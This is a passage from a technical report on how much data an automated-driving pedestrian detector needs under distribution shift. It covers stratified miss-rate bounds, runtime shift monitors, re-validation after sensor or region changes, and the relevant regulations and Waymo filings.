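| AI Act, Article 10 | "Sufficiently representative" | No | Identification of gaps, no number | Binding from the dates above |

Suppose a company has 50,000 labelled frames from German summers and 300 from Austrian winters, and wants to operate in both. Any of these documents would require it to consider whether 300 frames are enough. None gives a way to calculate the answer, so two competent assessors could disagree without either breaking a rule.

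A single limit for all data, such as a maximum permitted camera movement, would be too strict for some detectors and too loose for others, because detectors differ greatly in how well they cope with a moved camera. Requiring a minimum test result in each condition would avoid this problem, because it would apply to the finished model. But it would also require labelled data from every condition, which is expensive, and a decision about how finely to divide the ODD.

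### Deriving the ODD from the data

Developers usually write the ODD first and then collect data to cover it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the order for systems whose conditions are too complex for experts to describe fully. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe each recorded situation by numbers, such as speed and altitude, and treat it as a point.
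2. Give each point an affinity that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. Points with close neighbours have a wider reach than isolated ones.
3. For a new situation x, combine the affinities: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).
4. Count x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Developers set this threshold with held-back recordings, so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar situations.

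If two recorded points give a new situation affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give zero, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Developers can also specify conditions that must stay outside the ODD, and the method then shrinks the reach of recorded points near those conditions.

The researchers tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs they knew. More than 99% of the test situations that it placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of similar situations, it recognised only 59% of the valid test situations for one system and 46% for the other. The recordings had missed large parts of the true ODD.

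Excluding unfamiliar conditions is cautious, and the affinity could warn an operator that a system is leaving familiar conditions. But the ODD describes the conditions in the developers' data, which may differ from those in operation. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD excludes valid conditions missing from the data and can include unsafe conditions present in it. They didn't test what happens when operating conditions differ from those in development. The method also merges near-identical records, so the ODD's boundary doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs.

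An ODD derived from the data can make a data sufficiency argument circular, because the data cover it almost by construction. Recordings made only in summer would pass a completeness check against such an ODD, so passing is weak evidence that the data represent the roads where the car will drive.

An ODD can also fail to exclude a shift that its parameters don't describe. Suppose a company derives an ODD from summer recordings in Karlsruhe, using only speed, light, rainfall and temperature. A monitor could reject a snowy morning at −5 °C as outside the ODD, but a mild, dry afternoon in Phoenix would fall inside it. The ODD doesn't include vehicle length, although longer vehicles caused most of the Karlsruhe detector's performance loss on American data.

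Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert work, not replace it. Experts can use climate records, maps and vehicle registrations to list conditions that no one has recorded. Comparing their list with the derived ODD would show the company which data to collect next.

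## How can a safety case put a number on the remaining shift?

Developers can calculate an upper limit on how often a detector will fail in operation. They test it separately in each set of conditions, weight each failure rate by how often those conditions occur, and assume the detector always fails in untested conditions. They can compare this limit with a requirement, but its reliability depends on how well their list of conditions covers those the detector will meet in operation.

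### From the claim to the evidence

In this example, a car with a pedestrian detector will operate in two cities, A and B. The team counts encounters, each involving one pedestrian whom the car would hit within four seconds if neither changed course. The detector misses an encounter if it doesn't report the pedestrian in time. The four-second limit comes from *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system. The other numbers are invented.

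Suppose a hazard analysis of the whole car allows the detector to miss at most 2% of encounters, because a radar provides a second safeguard. The top claim of the data sufficiency argument is then that the data are sufficient to show a miss rate of at most 2% in the two cities. Five claims support it:

1. The strata cover the whole ODD. The evidence is maps, climate records and traffic counts. Any conditions without test data form a stratum of their own.
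2. The assumed share of encounters in each stratum, called its exposure, is realistic. The evidence is the planned routes and hours, pedestrian counts and weather records.
3. The test encounters represent their stratum. The evidence is a record of how the team drew them at random from many drives with the final sensor rig, and kept them out of training.
4. The miss rate in each tested stratum is below a stated limit. The evidence is the test results and a check of the labels.
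5. The limits, weighted by exposure, add up to no more than 2%.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built safety-case templates around similar steps. Their central formula, applied to this detector, is

operational miss rate = sum over all strata of (exposure × miss rate in the stratum)

Replacing each miss rate with its upper limit gives an upper limit on the total.

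| Stratum | Exposure | Upper limit on miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, daylight, no snow | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.0070 |
| City B, daylight, no snow | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0040 |
| Both cities, dark, no snow | 0.08 | 0.060 | 0.0048 |
| Both cities, snow | 0.02 | 1 (no test data) | 0.0200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0358 |

The total is 3.58%, so the team can't support its top claim. Snow accounts for only 2% of encounters but 56% of the total.

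A miss rate of 1 for snow is almost certainly too pessimistic, but the test data contain no evidence for a lower figure. One less cautious choice is the estimate in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020), which puts the failure rate after t successful tests at 1/(2 + t), or 1/2 for a stratum with no tests. This is the average if every failure rate is considered equally likely before testing, not an upper limit.

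Dong and colleagues divide the inputs into very small cells and set the failure rate to 1 only where a cell contains conflicting labels. For cells without data, they treat the model's majority answer as correct, assuming that the model does better than guessing in every cell. That assumption is risky after a shift. If a detector consistently missed pedestrians in snow, its majority answer would be "no pedestrian", and the calculation would count its misses as correct.

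The formula also requires the ODD to describe how often each input occurs, in addition to listing the permitted conditions. Pai defines a model's failure probability in the same way and calls a careful description of these frequencies a key requirement when defining the ODD.

The team wouldn't need strata to estimate the total if it could draw encounters at random from a full year of operation in both cities, but real recordings rarely have the right mix. With strata, the team can record many night drives and then give them a weight of only 8%. The sample within each stratum still has to match operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the general rule that a test case must be as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in real use. The test encounters in the dark should therefore come from the two cities in the same proportion as the car will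 meet them.

A weighted total can also hide a very high miss rate in a rare stratum. The team may therefore want a separate maximum miss rate for each stratum as well as the overall 2% limit.

### What a test without misses can show

If a detector misses a share p of encounters, the chance that n independent encounters contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate, which is approximately 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 300 encounters without a miss, the limit is about 1%. With one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 encounters, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n.

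The rule is well established in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also applies to subgroups such as age groups.

The rule needs a correction when there are several strata. Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with three tested strata, the chance that at least one limit is too low could reach 15%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the team divides 5% by three and calculates each limit at 98.3% confidence. The 3 in the rule then becomes −ln(0.05/3), or about 4.1. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for zero observed events in which the confidence level can be chosen. The limits in the table would require about 410, 205 and 69 encounters without a miss, instead of 300, 150 and 50.

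These numbers assume independent encounters. Because encounters within one drive or city are correlated, the team would need more of them.

The rule also shows why testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. A limit of one miss in a million would require three million independent encounters without a miss. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore combines test results with other evidence about a system's reliability.

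### Which change helps most

The team can lower the 3.58% by collecting more test data, narrowing the ODD, or adding a check that detects snow while the car is driving.

| Change | Upper limit on operational miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.58% |
| Halve the limit for City A in daylight | 3.23% |
| Test in snow and establish a limit of 10% | 1.78% |
| Exclude snow from the ODD | 1.61% |
| Add a check that misses 20% of snowy encounters | 1.98% |
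| Same check, with a fallback that fails 5% of the time | 2.06% |

Halving the limit for City A would take about 410 more encounters without a miss and would barely help. In snow, 44 such encounters would be enough for a limit of 10%. Snow would be a fourth tested stratum, so the others would need about 7% more encounters to keep their limits. Recording more in the team's usual conditions would therefore help least. Testing in snow might also show that the detector misses many pedestrians there, in which case it would need more training and then a fresh test.

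Excluding snow from the ODD requires no labels, but it reduces the risk only if the car stays out of snow. If snow sometimes starts during a trip and a tenth of the snowy encounters still happen, the limit is 1.81% instead of 1.61%. A narrower ODD therefore needs a way to detect when the car has left it.

With a check, the contribution of the untested stratum becomes

exposure × [m + (1 − m) × f]

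Here m is the share of snowy encounters in which the check fails to respond, and f is the share of the remaining snowy encounters in which the fallback, such as slowing down and stopping, fails to protect the pedestrian. With m = 0.20 and f = 0.05, the bracket is 0.24 and the contribution is 0.0048, which pushes the total back above 2%.

False alarms could add another 0.25 percentage points if the check also responded in 5% of ordinary encounters and the fallback failed in 5% of those.

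### Uncertain exposures

Nobody knows in advance exactly how often it will snow or how many people will walk at night. A test plan based on one guess can work badly if the guess is wrong. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) gives an example of a two-part program with a test plan that was best if users spent half their time on one part. If the true share was 52%, the plan fell only 0.1% short of the best achievable reliability, but at 62% it fell 3.4% short. The paper recommends choosing a plan that works reasonably well over the whole range of plausible usage.

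For the pedestrian detector, the team can replace each exposure with a range and calculate the worst mix:

1. Give every stratum its lowest plausible exposure.
2. Assign the remaining share to the stratum with the highest miss-rate limit until it reaches its maximum.
3. Continue with the next highest limit until the exposures add up to 1.

| Stratum | Plausible exposure | Worst mix | Contribution |
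|---|---|---|---|
| City A, daylight | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |
| City B, daylight | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.0042 |
| Both cities, dark | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0090 |
| Both cities, snow | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0400 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.0592 |

The overall limit rises from 3.58% to 5.92%, mostly because snow might be twice as common as the team assumed. If the new snow tests had established a limit of 10% for snow, the worst mix would give 2.32%. The overall limit would then meet the requirement with the expected exposures but not with the worst plausible ones, so the team would also have to improve the detector's results in the dark.

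### Too many strata

Four strata are too few for a real ODD. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) lists conditions for a self-parking car: two levels of vehicle lighting, five of surrounding light, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed. These give 1,350 combinations, or 2,700 if the car operates in two cities.

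Establishing a 1% limit in all 2,700 strata would take about 1,090 encounters in each without a miss, or 2.9 million in total. Part of this total comes from the correction for many strata, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 10.9. Testing each factor on its own would take far fewer encounters, but in the simulated driving results described earlier, the losses from several changes didn't simply add up.

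The weighted formula makes the problem more manageable because rare strata can remain untested. If the rarest 2,000 combinations together make up 0.1% of encounters, assuming a miss rate of 1 for all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The team can also merge strata, such as moderate and heavy rain, but the merged sample must then contain both in realistic proportions, and the result is valid only while those proportions hold.

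Images can't be divided this finely. Dong and colleagues needed 62,500 cells for a toy problem with two numbers per input, and they note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. For images, they estimate exposures from a much smaller set of learned features. They also warn that a dataset often doesn't match real exposures, because developers usually balance it so the model learns every class.

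### Detecting unfamiliar conditions while driving

A check during operation can target a named condition, such as snow, or anything that looks different from the training data. Named conditions are easier to check for because the car can often measure them directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, for example, propose continuously calculating confidence in a detector from measurements such as light, rain and fog. Developers can also test a snow check on recordings labelled only as snowy, without drawing a box around every pedestrian.

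Detecting unfamiliar inputs in general is much less reliable. Ferreira and colleagues conclude from their survey that current research is not enough to judge definitively how well the methods work, because evaluations differ and results conflict. In one comparison they cite, several methods did poorly despite good results in their original papers.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three checks on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One check compared the aircraft's position and angle with the ODD. Another compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with their range in the training data. The third looked for unusual values inside the model. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

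| Checks in use | Wrong results let through (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model's internal values | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three checks together removed about half of the errors. But the checks also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have removed 41% of the errors. An accepted result was therefore only slightly more trustworthy than without the checks. Dario and colleagues deliberately kept the image check simple, so more advanced methods may do better, but they too consider the number of false rejections too high for safety-critical use.

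The image check's performance also depended heavily on the type of disturbance. With strong noise or brightness, it rejected every image, including those the model handled correctly. With a medium blur like frosted glass, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the check missed 85% of those errors. If the snow check in the two-city example missed 85% of snowy encounters, the limit would be 3.28%, hardly better than the limit with no check.

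Hodge and colleagues caution that whether an input is familiar doesn't establish whether it is safe. Inputs that look almost like the training data but differ in meaning are particularly hard to detect. They also note that a check can be right 99% of the time and still leave serious hazards, and recommend setting a measurable requirement for it, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate.

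A simple measure of the shift sometimes works, at least in a simulator. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) steadily brightened the images for a simulated car, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The steering model still followed the reference path after an increase of 40, was at its limit at 80, and failed at 120. Sikar and Garcez propose that a car should hand over control once the measured difference from the training images exceeds such a threshold. But they found the threshold by comparing the model's steering with the correct steering, and a brightness threshold does not measure the shift caused by unfamiliar clothing or vehicles.

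The check also takes time to respond. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the average delay before the alarm was 8.2 time steps when the new conditions were known in advance and 12.4 when they were not. At ten steps per second, a car going 50 km/h would travel 17 m in 12.4 steps. Encounters during the delay count toward m, the check's miss rate.

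The right fallback also depends on how the system uses the detector. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway, as can handing control to a person when the situation requires a fast reaction. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the check is meant to prevent braking for objects that aren't pedestrians, so it rejects detections that don't resemble the training data. If it rejected a real pedestrian in unusual clothing, the check would cause a miss.

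### Counting the check's own misses

The check's miss rate, like the detector's, needs an upper limit from test data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to collect such data for a monitor that either allows a car's planned path or intervenes. When the monitor allows the plan, later recordings usually show whether that was right. When it intervenes, engineers have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, because a safe stop doesn't prove that stopping was necessary.

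In their example, the log for one set of conditions contains 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. The safety argument depends on the misses as a share of the situations that required an intervention, not of all 50,000 decisions. If only 20 situations required one, the monitor missed 10% of them, and the 95% upper confidence limit would be 28%.

This calculation is impossible if the logs record failures without their type. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also note that successive decisions are not independent, so their basic model is approximate.

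The developers can't measure m for conditions that nobody has foreseen. They can test the check on conditions deliberately left out of training, but unforeseen conditions may be harder to detect. Until there is evidence for a lower value, the cautious choice is m = 1, which gives the check no credit in the calculation.

### Differences that nobody thought of

The main objection to this method is that strata describe only the differences someone thought of. An engineer who divided the Karlsruhe detector's ODD by weather, light and road type would have had no stratum for longer cars, so the calculation would have produced a wrongly low number for Phoenix. Hodge and colleagues make the related point that the "long tail" of rare situations makes a probabilistic assessment unlikely to achieve good coverage.

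Unknown differences matter less if the test encounters are a recent random sample from the city where the car will operate. Suppose many people in City B carry large umbrellas against the sun. A random sample from City B includes them in the right proportion, even if no engineer has thought about umbrellas. Unknown differences become a problem when the sample comes from elsewhere, or when something changes after the test, such as a sudden increase in electric scooters.

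Developers can measure how much their strata leave out by testing the whole calculation on cities that they have already labelled:

1. Leave out one city and calculate a limit for it from the other cities' test results and its own exposures.
2. Measure the miss rate on a random labelled sample from that city.
3. Check whether the measured rate is below the limit.
4. Repeat this for every city.

A rate clearly above the limit shows that the strata omit something important, but not what it is. Even if the limit held in each of ten independent cities, it could still fail in up to 26% of similar cities, at 95% confidence, and a company with only two cities can learn almost nothing this way.

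Published tests of this kind are rare. The runway test by Dario and colleagues comes close because none of its 79 runways appeared in the training data. But they don't report the model's accuracy on new images of the training runways, so the result doesn't show how much of the 20.2% error rate comes from the change of runway.

Monitoring can reveal a missing difference after the car enters service. The team has to label a random sample of encounters, not only those that the check flagged, and it needs another source, such as a second sensor, to find pedestrians the detector missed. Suppose it labels 300 random encounters in City B each month. If the true miss rate is at the limit of 2%, it should find about six misses, and an alarm set at 12 or more misses would go off falsely in about 2% of months. But if the miss rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off in only about 54% of months, so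 the team could easily take two months or more to notice.

Counting how often a human driver takes over is easier, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns against treating such data, or extrapolations of past trends, as evidence of safety. The number of takeovers also depends on the routes and on how cautious the drivers are.

Since monitoring detects problems only after they occur, it makes sense to start with few cars. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that ties the size of a deployment to the evidence gathered so far. Exposure stays low at first, and safe operation gradually tightens the limits and justifies a larger fleet. The new evidence applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove, so a summer without misses would leave the limit for snow at 1.

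## What must be redone when the sensors or the region change after approval?

After a sensor change, developers have to measure a detector's accuracy again in every stratum, because their old results came from the old sensors. When a new region is added, the old results remain valid for the old regions until developers retrain the model for the new region. Most of the written rules require companies to assess such changes but don't specify how much evidence is enough.

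### Tracing the effects of a change

Engineers use change impact analysis to find out what else in a system a change affects, and so what to check again. In ordinary software, they can often trace the effects through the code. If they change the function that controls the wipers, and nothing in the braking software depends on it, the old brake test results are usually still valid.

A learned model has no such boundaries. Lowering a camera changes nearly every pixel of every image, and each pixel can influence any output through millions of parameters. Inspecting the code won't show which outputs are affected, because the move doesn't change the code. The effects of retraining are just as hard to contain, because adding winter images to the training data can change any parameter, including those that matter on dry summer roads.

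Even if every output changes, the changes may be harmless. If a pedestrian's confidence score drops from 0.93 to 0.91, the detector probably still reports the pedestrian. Developers have to test to find the harmful effects. They can still trace dependencies in the safety case, where each claim rests on particular datasets and results.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Describe the change in measurable terms. For a camera, these include its position, angle, field of view and resolution. For a region, they include the climate, road rules, road markings and typical vehicles.
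2. Trace which claims, datasets and test results depend on what changed.
3. Screen the change cheaply. For sensors, calculate a distance between the two rigs, or run the detector on old scenes redrawn from the new viewpoint. For a region, run it on a few unlabelled drives and look for obvious failures.
4. Collect a random labelled sample under the new conditions, from many drives, and keep it out of training.
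5. Compare the results with the old ones, stratum by stratum.
6. If a stratum fails, retrain the model. Then test it on fresh data from the new conditions and again on the old conditions.
7. Update the safety case. Replace results that no longer apply, recalculate the overall limit, and record why the remaining evidence is still valid.

Screening can show that a model needs retraining before anyone pays for labels, but a good screening result can't replace the fourth step. For example, the Rig Contrastive Distance underestimated the losses in CamShift.

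Aviation has long used the seventh step. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019) gives regulators a systematic way to assess a safety case written for one change to an operational service.

In the fifth step, it helps to test the old and new versions on the same encounters. For example, a test car could carry cameras at both heights and meet a hypothetical 1,000 pedestrians.

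| | Low camera: detected | Low camera: missed |
|---|---|---|
| High camera: detected | 962 | 18 |
| High camera: missed | 6 | 14 |

The miss rate is 2.0% with the high camera and 3.2% with the low one, a difference of 1.2 points. Only the 24 encounters where the two cameras had different outcomes contribute to that difference, and its standard error is √(24 − 12²/1,000)/1,000, or 0.49 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the low camera is almost certainly worse. If these miss rates had come from separate sets of 1,000 encounters, the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.6 points, and the team couldn't rule out that the cameras were equally good.

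### A camera moved 50 cm lower

In the safety-case example, the pedestrian detector's team excluded snow from the ODD, which gave an upper limit of 1.61% on the operational miss rate. The company now wants to use the detector in a smaller car, with the camera 50 cm lower, in the same two cities.

The assumed exposures and most of the hazard analysis remain valid if the smaller car drives the same routes at the same hours. But a lower camera sees less over parked cars, so a child stepping out between them may come into view later. None of the measured miss rates applies to the new car. Any check that compares images with the training data also needs new thresholds.

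For screening, the team redraws its labelled test scenes from both the old and the new camera height. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in the original images, 2% in those redrawn from the old height and 5% in those redrawn from the new height. Redrawing then accounts for about 1 percentage point of the increase and the lower camera for about 3. This split is rough because images redrawn from a new viewpoint probably have more flaws, but a loss this large would justify retraining before labelling any new data.

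The team retrains on the redrawn scenes and then records real encounters with the low camera. To restore the old limits in all three strata, it again needs about 684 independent encounters without a miss, 410 of them in City A by daylight. If the system misses once in City A by daylight, the team needs about 605 encounters there instead of 410.

The old test recordings can't supply these encounters because they show the road from the wrong height. They are still useful if the company also wants to install the retrained model in its larger car. If the larger car keeps the old model, its evidence is unaffected.

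### A first winter city

Now suppose the company takes the original car to City C, where snow is common for several months a year. The results from Cities A and B remain valid for those cities, but they don't cover City C, even in dry daylight, because its streets and traffic are different.

Winter may also change the requirement. At 50 km/h, the car travels 56 m in the four seconds that define an encounter. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, typical of a dry road, it needs 14 m to brake to a stop, which leaves 3 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking. With a coefficient of 0.2, plausible for packed snow, it needs 49 m, which leaves less than half a second. The team would have to require earlier detection or lower the car's speed. At 30 km/h on the same snow, the car would have 1.9 seconds.

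The table gives a possible test plan for City C, with invented exposures and the same overall requirement of 2%.

| Stratum | Exposure | Target limit on miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, no snow | 0.70 | 0.8% | 548 | 0.56% |
| Dark, no snow | 0.15 | 2.5% | 175 | 0.38% |
| Daylight, snow | 0.11 | 5% | 88 | 0.55% |
| Dark, snow | 0.04 | 10% | 44 | 0.40% |
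| Total | 1.00 | | 855 | 1.89% |

The 44 encounters in dark, snowy conditions should come from several storms. If they all came from one storm and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, they would count as only 14 independent encounters.

The team can't collect the snowy encounters in July. It could start in summer with snow excluded from the ODD, record the first winter's snow with a safety driver at the wheel, and lift the exclusion only if the results are good enough.

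If the detector fails in snow and the team retrains it, the results from Cities A and B don't apply to the new model. But the team can run the new model on the stored test encounters from those cities, which requires no new driving or labels, though repeated use gradually weakens the stored test set. The team can't reuse the encounters this way after moving a camera, because they were recorded from the old position. The team could also keep the old model in Cities A and B, where its results still apply, but it would then have two models to maintain.

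| Evidence | Camera 50 cm lower | First winter city |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Mostly valid, but check hidden pedestrians | Redo for snow and ice |
| Exposures | Valid on the same routes | New estimates needed |
| Old training recordings | Useful, especially if redrawn | Useful |
| Old test results | Valid only for the old car | Valid in the old cities until the model changes |
| Old test recordings | Unusable for the new car | Reusable for a retrained model |
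| Checks during operation | Reset thresholds | Test again, including in snow |

### ISO 26262 and UL 4600

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, distinguishes changing an existing product from modifying it to create a new one. Both require an impact analysis. When a company reuses a product, the analysis must also cover changes in its surroundings, such as its position in the vehicle and its operating conditions. Mounting a camera lower or moving to a city with winter weather should therefore trigger an analysis.

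The standard is a poor fit for the main problem, however, because it addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. A camera can work properly at its new height while the detector estimates distances incorrectly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that perform badly without a fault.

Under UL 4600, the safety case has to remain valid throughout the product's life, so a team that moves a camera must re-examine every argument that relied on its old position. According to the scope text published by ANSI, the American standards institute, the standard's lists of topics are not exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add whatever else is relevant. Working through the lists is therefore not enough to show that a change is harmless.

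### UN rules on updates and automated driving

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates through a process that includes checking whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. The manufacturer can use an identification number to show which approved software a vehicle has. According to the copy of the regulation on the website Glama, this number represents the software that contributes to the vehicle's approved characteristics.

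Such a number doesn't reflect every relevant change. If a manufacturer lowers a camera without changing the software, the number can stay the same even though the detector has become less accurate. General approval rules should partly fill this gap, because manufacturers must also report changes to the vehicle that affect its approved performance.

Officials are still working out how updates affect existing approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to let manufacturers apply for new approvals when hardware changes during production, with separate software versions for new cars and cars already on the road. Manufacturers would have to provide information on the hardware and software that influence performance, and testers would avoid duplicate tests where possible. For a learned model, it is hard to decide which tests are duplicates. A braking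 test done on the old car may not need repeating, but a pedestrian test with the camera 50 cm lower does not duplicate the earlier one.

On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified countries of a separate draft regulation for automated driving systems. The draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

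The draft relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the automated driving system, and virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A developer who wants to use redrawn images as evidence would therefore have to show that they are realistic enough, and one way is the comparison with scenes redrawn from the original height.

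### Changes planned in advance

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change made after the system reaches the market is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

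Like the data rules in Article 10, this could apply to roadside traffic cameras but doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars. If an operator moved the cameras to lower poles, the result would depend on whether the original assessment covered that height and, if not, whether the system still met the requirements.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. The plan has three parts:

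- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making and testing them, with the data, retraining method and acceptance criteria
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. For example, a plan could allow retraining for a new type of scanner if the model reaches a stated accuracy on labelled images from that scanner.

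A similar plan for a car could permit camera heights between 1.1 and 1.6 m. It would specify the retraining method, the strata, the number of labelled encounters and the highest acceptable miss rate in each stratum. The company would avoid a second approval but would still need labels from every new camera position. Such a plan works best for changes with a clear range. A plan covering "any city in Europe" would be much harder to justify, because nobody can list in advance everything that differs between cities.

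### California's permit amendments

California has some of the most specific rules on changes. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to get an amended permit before they make any of seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restricted condition, such as snow
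- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted these rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

Operating in City C would require an amendment if the city were in California, and so would lifting its snow exclusion. The smaller car would need one because it is a new model. But a change of sensors isn't on the list of changes that require an amendment, so a company that replaced every camera on an approved model wouldn't need one for that reason alone. Another clause lets the DMV suspend a permit if a manufacturer takes more than ten business days to report a change to the information in its application. That might cover a sensor change, but reporting a change is much less demanding than proving that it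 is safe.

To amend a permit, most manufacturers must submit a description of an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD), compared with 50,000 miles for the original permit. Heavy trucks need 250,000 miles for an amendment, up to 200,000 of which can be in other states.

The same 25,000-mile test requirement applies whether a company adds a new vehicle or extends its operating hours, although a new vehicle can cause a far larger shift. The requirement also sets no minimum for each condition. If 2% of the miles were snowy, the company would have tested only 500 miles in snow.

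Driving 25,000 independent miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car crashes less than once in about 8,300 miles. Human drivers have serious crashes far less often than that, so the evidence about rare failures has to come from the safety case. The California DMV allows road tests or simulation to support the safety case and doesn't set a required result for each stratum.

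The rules also let the DMV restrict a permit instead of suspending it, for example by reducing the fleet or excluding certain weather. This suits seasonal problems, because a company whose cars fail in snow could keep operating in dry conditions while it collects new evidence.

### Waymo's new vehicle and sensors

Waymo has recently changed its vehicle, its sensors and its operating area. Its fifth-generation system runs on the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV, and the sixth generation debuted on the Ojai, an electric van. Electrek reports that the new system has 13 cameras, down from 29, and four lidars, down from five. It also has six radars, and the combined number of cameras, lidars and radars is 42% lower than before.

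A rig with fewer cameras can still provide as much information. Waymo (2026) says it could use fewer cameras because its new 17-megapixel ones outperform the old ones. It also redesigned the lidars and the radar software. A measure of how much two rigs differ would miss some of the most important differences if it ignored resolution, so Waymo would have needed to test the new rig directly.

When Waymo (2024) presented the new system in August 2024, it described those tests in general terms. They covered individual components and the whole system, using structured trials, road driving and simulation. By then, the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. Driverless operation with the new system began in February 2026, initially for employees and their guests.

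Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator, shows that on 21 November 2025 the DMV approved the Ojai vehicle and a larger area that includes Sacramento and San Diego. The DMV adopted its current rules five months later, so this approval is not an example of the new 25,000-mile requirement in use.

The filing gives the same ODD for the Jaguar and the Ojai. It includes all road types, all speed limits, all hours, rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. This kind of ODD describes only external conditions, so it doesn't change when 13 cameras replace 29.

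In its announcements, Waymo doesn't compare the two systems' accuracy, even on average. It also doesn't report how many labelled scenes came from the new sensors, how much retraining the models needed, or what results would have delayed the launch. The company may well have this evidence and may have shown some of it to regulators, but outsiders can't use the announcements to check whether, for example, the new system detects pedestrians in the dark as well as the old one did.

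Waymo reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles up to February 2026. Those miles came from earlier hardware, because its sixth-generation hardware was only then starting to drive without a human at the wheel. They are good evidence about much of the system, such as its handling of traffic rules and its remote support, but much weaker evidence about what the new cameras and lidars will miss.

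In 2024, Waymo also said that experience from earlier hardware drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate a new generation. The claim about training is plausible, since Tanaka and colleagues found that data from a taxi and a bus with different lidars improved detection on both. For validation, however, old results can replace new tests only if Waymo has shown that the old and new sensors give similar results in the relevant conditions, and its announcements don't include such a comparison.

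### Waymo's new cities

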